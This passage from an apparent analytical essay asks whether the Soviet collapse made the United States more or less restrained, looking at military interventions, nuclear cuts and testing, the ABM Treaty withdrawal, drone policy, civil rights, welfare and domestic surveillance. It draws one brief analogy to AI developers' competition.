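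Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, tested the increase statistically. They found significantly more interventions after 1990, even after controlling for the tendency of one intervention to lead to another and for several other influences that theorists consider important. They conclude that unipolarity may draw the leading state into more disputes without necessarily increasing disputes worldwide.

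The kind of intervention changed too. Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022) reports that American hostility was roughly proportional to that of US adversaries until the Cold War ended. The United States then escalated while its adversaries de-escalated. It also says that Kushi and Toft rank the Cold War among the most active eras and the years since 2001 only third. This ranking seems to be based on totals, which favour the Cold War because it lasted more than twice as long as the later period in the data.

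All such counts depend on what the researchers treat as a separate intervention. An earlier tally by the same project, in the Center for Strategic Studies' *MIP Research*, lists more than 500 interventions, over a third of them after 1999. In the later version, about 18% date from 2000 onward. Both show an increase after the Cold War, but its size is uncertain.

### Small operations, good causes and September 11

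People who doubt that losing a rival made the United States more aggressive can point out that much of the new activity was small or routine. In *For the Record*, Cobble, Gaffney and Gorenburg (2005) counted the days each American armed service spent responding to crises abroad, leaving out the Vietnam War. A ten-day operation involving both the navy and the air force counts as 20 days. The total rose from 17,382 days in the 1980s to 66,930 in the 1990s, but the number of responses rose only from about 230 to 280.

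Most of the extra days came from Somalia, Haiti, the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. Cobble and his colleagues don't think the increase was a big strategic change, because each situation had its own causes and some of the operations turned into routine patrols. They also warn that a day of patrolling counts as much as a day of heavy fighting. Combat, or operations very close to it, took up only 6% of the days between 1989 and 2003.

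This shows that the United States wasn't constantly attacking people in the 1990s, but it is a less convincing argument that the Soviet collapse didn't matter. Iraq had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 and bought many of its weapons there. American pilots probably could not have patrolled Iraq's skies for 12 years if a Soviet government had still been protecting it. In 1999 Russia objected strongly when NATO bombed Serbia without the approval of the United Nations Security Council, but didn't try to stop the bombing by force.

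Several operations also had humanitarian aims. American troops went into Somalia to protect food deliveries during a famine, and NATO acted in Bosnia and Kosovo against forces that were killing or expelling civilians. Kushi and Toft note that some scholars see these operations as part of a new norm under which governments that abuse their people lose their protection from outside interference. Critics reply that such interventions have usually failed to achieve their humanitarian aims.

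Both can be right about motives and results without settling how restrained the United States was, because a government that uses force for a good cause is still using force. More restraint also isn't always better. In Rwanda in 1994, the United States had no rival to fear and chose not to stop a genocide that killed at least 500,000 people. With no rival to block it, the United States could intervene abroad, but its leaders still decided case by case whether to do so.

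The attacks of September 11 are the most serious alternative explanation for the long wars. Any American president would have wanted to respond to the killing of nearly 3,000 people. *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force* (Toft and Kushi, 2023) argues that the attacks also led Americans to see their enemies as irrational, which made negotiation seem pointless. But the paper also blames habits of intervention left over from the Cold War and American leaders' loss of fear that a small conflict might end in nuclear war.

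The United States invaded Afghanistan in response to the September 11 attacks, but the Soviet collapse helps explain why it was able to. Afghanistan had bordered the Soviet Union, and in 2001 American forces used bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, both former Soviet republics. The attacks can't explain the increase in interventions during the 1990s.

### Thousands of warheads given up

The United States became more restrained about nuclear weapons at about the same time. On September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H.W. Bush announced a set of cuts known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. He ordered the military to eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, and to remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

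Bush cancelled several missile programmes and took bombers off alert. By the end of the day after his speech, the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years, according to Koch in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. Koch explains that the United States acted on its own but challenged the Soviet Union to do something similar. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded within nine days with cuts of his own.

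The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years in the early 1990s, according to *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (Young, 2016). That was about six times as fast as the cuts made during the Cold War, when the stockpile took 23 years from 1967 to fall by almost 10,000.

Bush gave the Soviet Union's decline as his main reason. He said a surprise Soviet invasion of western Europe was "no longer a realistic threat", so the United States could give up weapons meant to stop one. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that he was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. American leaders had therefore known about these options when the Soviet Union was stronger, but acted on them only when they felt safer. This is good evidence that rivalry reduces restraint.

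But the Soviet Union still existed when Bush spoke, and he wanted it to withdraw its short-range weapons too. The coup had made many Americans wonder whether anyone was properly in charge of the Soviet arsenal, and a withdrawal by both sides would leave fewer Soviet warheads scattered among unstable republics. Bush also made some of his later proposals conditional. In January 1992 he offered to eliminate all American land-based missiles with several warheads if the former Soviet republics dismantled theirs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Would Cut Warheads by Half if Ex-Soviets Do So* (1992).

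The United States also gave up fairly little through this restraint. It had little use for nuclear artillery shells except against a Soviet army in Germany, and Bush kept air-dropped nuclear bombs in Europe. He asked Congress to fully fund the new B-2 bomber and research into missile defence. An AI developer would give up much more by setting aside its best model after a rival fell behind, because the model would still have many other uses.

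### The end of nuclear tests

Congress ended American nuclear testing over President Bush's objections. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to Soviet tests in October 1991, and many members of Congress wanted the United States to do the same. In September 1992 Congress passed a law that stopped tests for nine months, allowed only a few after that, and banned them from late 1996 unless another country tested. Bush signed it the next month, partly because it also funded a large physics project in his home state of Texas.

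The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test on September 23, 1992. President Clinton extended the testing halt in 1993 and kept it in place after China tested a weapon that October. The halt continued after India and Pakistan conducted tests in 1998 and after the Senate refused in 1999 to approve a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

The Soviet decline made the halt in American nuclear testing easier to accept but didn't guarantee it. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests for about 18 months starting in 1985, but the Reagan administration kept testing. In 1992 the president and Congress faced the same weakened rival but disagreed about testing, so the outcome depended on American politics. The halt then continued even when other countries tested.

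Rivalry later became an argument for nuclear testing again. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. His energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

### Leaving the missile treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The limits protected each country's ability to retaliate. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to get through.

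In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it did in June 2002. He said the treaty belonged to the Cold War and prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it would no longer be bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

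The American government could ignore Russian objections in 2001 much more safely than it could have ignored Soviet ones in 1981. Russia couldn't afford a new arms race, and Bush no longer considered it an enemy. People who think rivals keep power in check would expect a leader to abandon inconvenient limits then. Bush's father had already hinted at this in the 1991 speech, when he asked the Soviet Union to accept limited missile defences while he was cutting warheads.

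Bush had campaigned for a missile shield in 2000, before the attacks of September 11 made it easier for him to argue for one, and many Republicans had disliked the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for years. The United States also continued to cut its arsenal. In May 2002, weeks before leaving the treaty, it agreed with Russia that each would reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012.

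The missile cuts and the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are easier to explain together than separately. Once its rival was weaker, the United States needed fewer missiles and had less reason to accept limits on a missile defence it wanted.

When Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States had abandoned that restraint when Russia was weak, and it was hard to recover once Russia was stronger. Sokov and Potter warned in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018) that the whole system of American and Russian reductions was unravelling. The treaty banning the two countries' medium-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

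### Armed drones

Armed drones are a better parallel for AI than nuclear weapons, because the United States had few competitors in using them and wanted to use them often. Before the September 11 attacks, its officials were cautious. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel publicly criticised Israel's targeted killings. As late as September 4, George Tenet, the head of the CIA, doubted whether his agency should fire missiles from a drone, and he later told the commission that investigated the attacks that "this was new ground."

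The September 11 attacks removed most of that hesitation. Armed American drones were flying over Afghanistan by October 2001. In November 2002 the CIA used one to kill six people in a car in Yemen, where the United States was not at war. The first strike in Pakistan followed in 2004, and outside researchers counted more than 100 there in 2010 alone. The militants had no drones to strike back with, and an American pilot could fly a drone from a base in Nevada without risking capture.

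No rival government forced the United States to restrict its drone programme, but some officials worried about how others would use the technology later. In a speech in April 2012, John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that "we are establishing precedents that other nations may follow". He argued that the United States had to use drones responsibly if it wanted others to do the same. This kind of restraint comes from expecting future rivals, and it resembles Ikenberry's idea that a leader binds itself because its advantage won't last.

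In November 2012, Scott Shane reported in the New York Times that the Obama administration had hurried to write down its rules before that month's election, in case Obama lost. His officials trusted themselves with loosely defined powers but were less sure about a successor.

Obama signed the resulting guidance in May 2013. Outside areas of active fighting, the government could kill someone only if the person was a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and capture wasn't feasible. Officials also had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt.

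The guidance can't have caused most of the decline in strikes in Pakistan, which had already fallen by more than half from their peak. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Obama had secretly exempted the CIA's campaign there from the guidance's requirement of an imminent threat. In January 2015 a strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, an American and an Italian. The CIA hadn't known they were in the building.

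In 2017 President Trump replaced Obama's 2013 rules for drone strikes with looser ones that dropped the imminent threat requirement and left more decisions to commanders. President Biden tightened the rules in 2022, and Trump's second administration relaxed them again in early 2025, according to press reports. The rules changed with the president, which fits the view that restraint comes from inside a country. If fear of other countries' drones had been the main influence, the rules should have become steadily stricter, because many more countries had armed drones by 2025 than in 2013.

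Rivalry did affect drone sales. For years the United States refused to sell large armed drones to most countries, partly because of an international agreement on missile technology. China, which isn't part of the agreement, sold its own drones to some of the customers the Americans had turned away. In 2020 the Trump administration loosened its interpretation of the agreement, complaining that countries outside it had an unfair advantage.

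### Segregation in front of the world

A rival can also affect how a government treats its own people, even if the rival can't reach them. After 1945 the United States told Asian and African countries that democracy offered them more than communism, while many American states still segregated schools by race. Soviet newspapers reported American lynchings and segregation at length.

The legal historian Mary Dudziak argued in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that this embarrassment made federal officials more willing to support reform. Her evidence includes a December 1952 brief in which the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, in the case that became *Brown v. Board of Education*. The department warned that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and quoted the secretary of state on the damage to foreign relations.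 When the Court ruled against segregation in 1954, the government's radio station, Voice of America, quickly broadcast the news around the world.

In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent federal troops to protect them. Explaining his decision on television, he said that America's enemies were "gloating over this incident". He also said he had a duty to enforce the courts' orders, and that duty alone might have been enough to make him send the troops.

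Lawyers for the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation, had been challenging segregation since the 1930s, before the Cold War began, and the Court's decision in *Brown* didn't mention foreign affairs. Dudziak claims that the Cold War gave these lawyers a useful argument and gave presidents another reason to listen. She adds that it encouraged changes that looked good abroad. Ending legal segregation improved the country's image more than slowly reducing poverty among Black Americans would have.

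US civil rights law didn't return to its earlier state after 1991. George H. W. Bush signed a new Civil Rights Act that November, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, and Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act by a huge majority in 2006. The Supreme Court struck down an important part of the renewed act, but not until 2013, 22 years after the Soviet collapse. A reform that a rival helped bring about may therefore outlast the rival, once laws and voters support the change.

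### Welfare as a weapon

The two blocs also competed over which could give ordinary people a better life. Communist governments promised jobs, housing and medical care, and Western governments worried that their own workers might find these attractive. West Germans could compare their pensions with those of relatives in the East.

*Guns and Butter?* (2011), by Herbert Obinger and Carina Schmitt, compares social spending on both sides of the Iron Curtain and finds statistical support for the idea that rivalry between the blocs helped welfare states grow. The result suggests that a government might treat its citizens better if it fears they will prefer a rival's system. Facebook's users had a similar influence over the company when they could still switch to another network.

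Such a test can't easily rule out other things that were increasing at the time. Western countries were getting richer, their populations were ageing, and trade unions and left-wing parties were strong. Any of these could have raised spending without Soviet influence.

Events after 1991 don't support a simple version of the theory. Rich countries spent roughly a sixth of their national income on public welfare in 1990 and about a fifth in 2019. Ageing populations account for some of the increase, so governments might still have become less generous to each person. In 1996 the United States ended its federal guarantee of cash support for poor families with children, but Clinton had promised in his 1992 campaign to change the system, for reasons that had little to do with Russia. Voters who had come to depend on pensions and health care could defend them without pressure from a foreign rival,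 as with civil rights.

### Repression in the name of the Cold War

The same rivalry gave the American government reasons to treat its citizens worse. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. In 1949 a court convicted 11 leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Senator Joseph McCarthy became famous in 1950 by claiming to know of communists in the State Department, and he kept making accusations until the Senate censured him in 1954. Thousands of people lost their jobs in these years, often because of their opinions or friends.

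The anti-communist campaign also targeted people whom Soviet criticism might have helped. In 1950 the State Department took away the passport of Paul Robeson, a Black singer who had criticised American racism while abroad. Although the Cold War made officials more sympathetic to civil rights, it also gave them an excuse to spy on the movement's best-known leader. In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy let the FBI tap Martin Luther King's telephones because one of King's advisers had past links to the Communist Party.

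The worst abuses ended before the Soviet threat did. Between 1975 and 1978, after newspapers and a Senate committee had exposed illegal spying on Americans, Congress investigated the intelligence agencies and required them to get court orders for domestic wiretaps in national security cases. Journalists, courts and legislators had made the government more restrained while the Soviet Union still had as many nuclear weapons as ever.

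After 2001 the government expanded surveillance again, which suggests that a government can find a reason to watch its citizens without a great rival. The new enemy had no army, navy or territory comparable to the Soviet Union's. The government collected records of most Americans' phone calls until Congress stopped the practice in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed it.

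### What a comparison across 1991 can show

The Soviet Union fell only once, and many other things changed at about the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of losing a rival. Precision weapons let American aircraft destroy a target with far fewer bombs and casualties, so the United States might have used force more often even with a strong rival. Civil wars also broke out in Yugoslavia and Somalia after the Cold War order collapsed. Monteiro himself says the period was too short to test theories about unipolarity.

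The timing helps separate some of the causes. Bush announced his cuts to the nuclear arsenal within weeks of the Moscow coup and attributed them to the declining Soviet threat, so the connection is fairly clear. Interventions also increased before September 11, but the long wars, the drone campaign and the expansion of surveillance all followed the attacks. They are better evidence of how an unrivalled state acted after a shock than of how it acted immediately after losing its rival.

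After the Soviet Union fell, the United States became more restrained with weapons it had needed mainly against the Soviets, and less restrained in using force against weaker opponents. It scrapped nuclear artillery, but it bombed Iraq and Serbia and later used drones in countries that couldn't retaliate in kind. The first change supports the view that rivalry reduces restraint, and the second supports the view that rivals keep power in check. A single measure of the country's overall restraint would hide most of what happened.

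American politics mattered throughout. Congress stopped nuclear tests against the president's wishes, and successive presidents rewrote the rules on drones. Limits backed by law or by many voters generally lasted longer than those a president could change alone. But the loss of a rival also affected which limits were possible, since even a determined Congress would have found it harder to stop testing in 1982, while the Soviet Union was still a rival.

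The return of great-power rivals is another test. Toft and Kushi predicted in 2023 that China's growing strength would make the United States more careful about using force, though they said it might instead become more assertive. The war in Ukraine gives their prediction some support. After Russia invaded in 2022, Biden sent weapons but refused to send troops because he didn't want a war between nuclear powers.

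But China's rise didn't stop the United States from going to war with Iran in 2026. *The Unipolar Delusion* (Gvalia and Lebanidze, 2026) argues that American officials accept that great-power competition has returned but still act as though nobody can challenge them. The Loop's *Why regime-change wars return when world order is in transition* argues instead that a weakening order encourages such wars because states are looking for new allies and advantages. Either way, a strong rival seems to protect mainly the countries it is willing to fight for, and China was not willing to fight for Iran.
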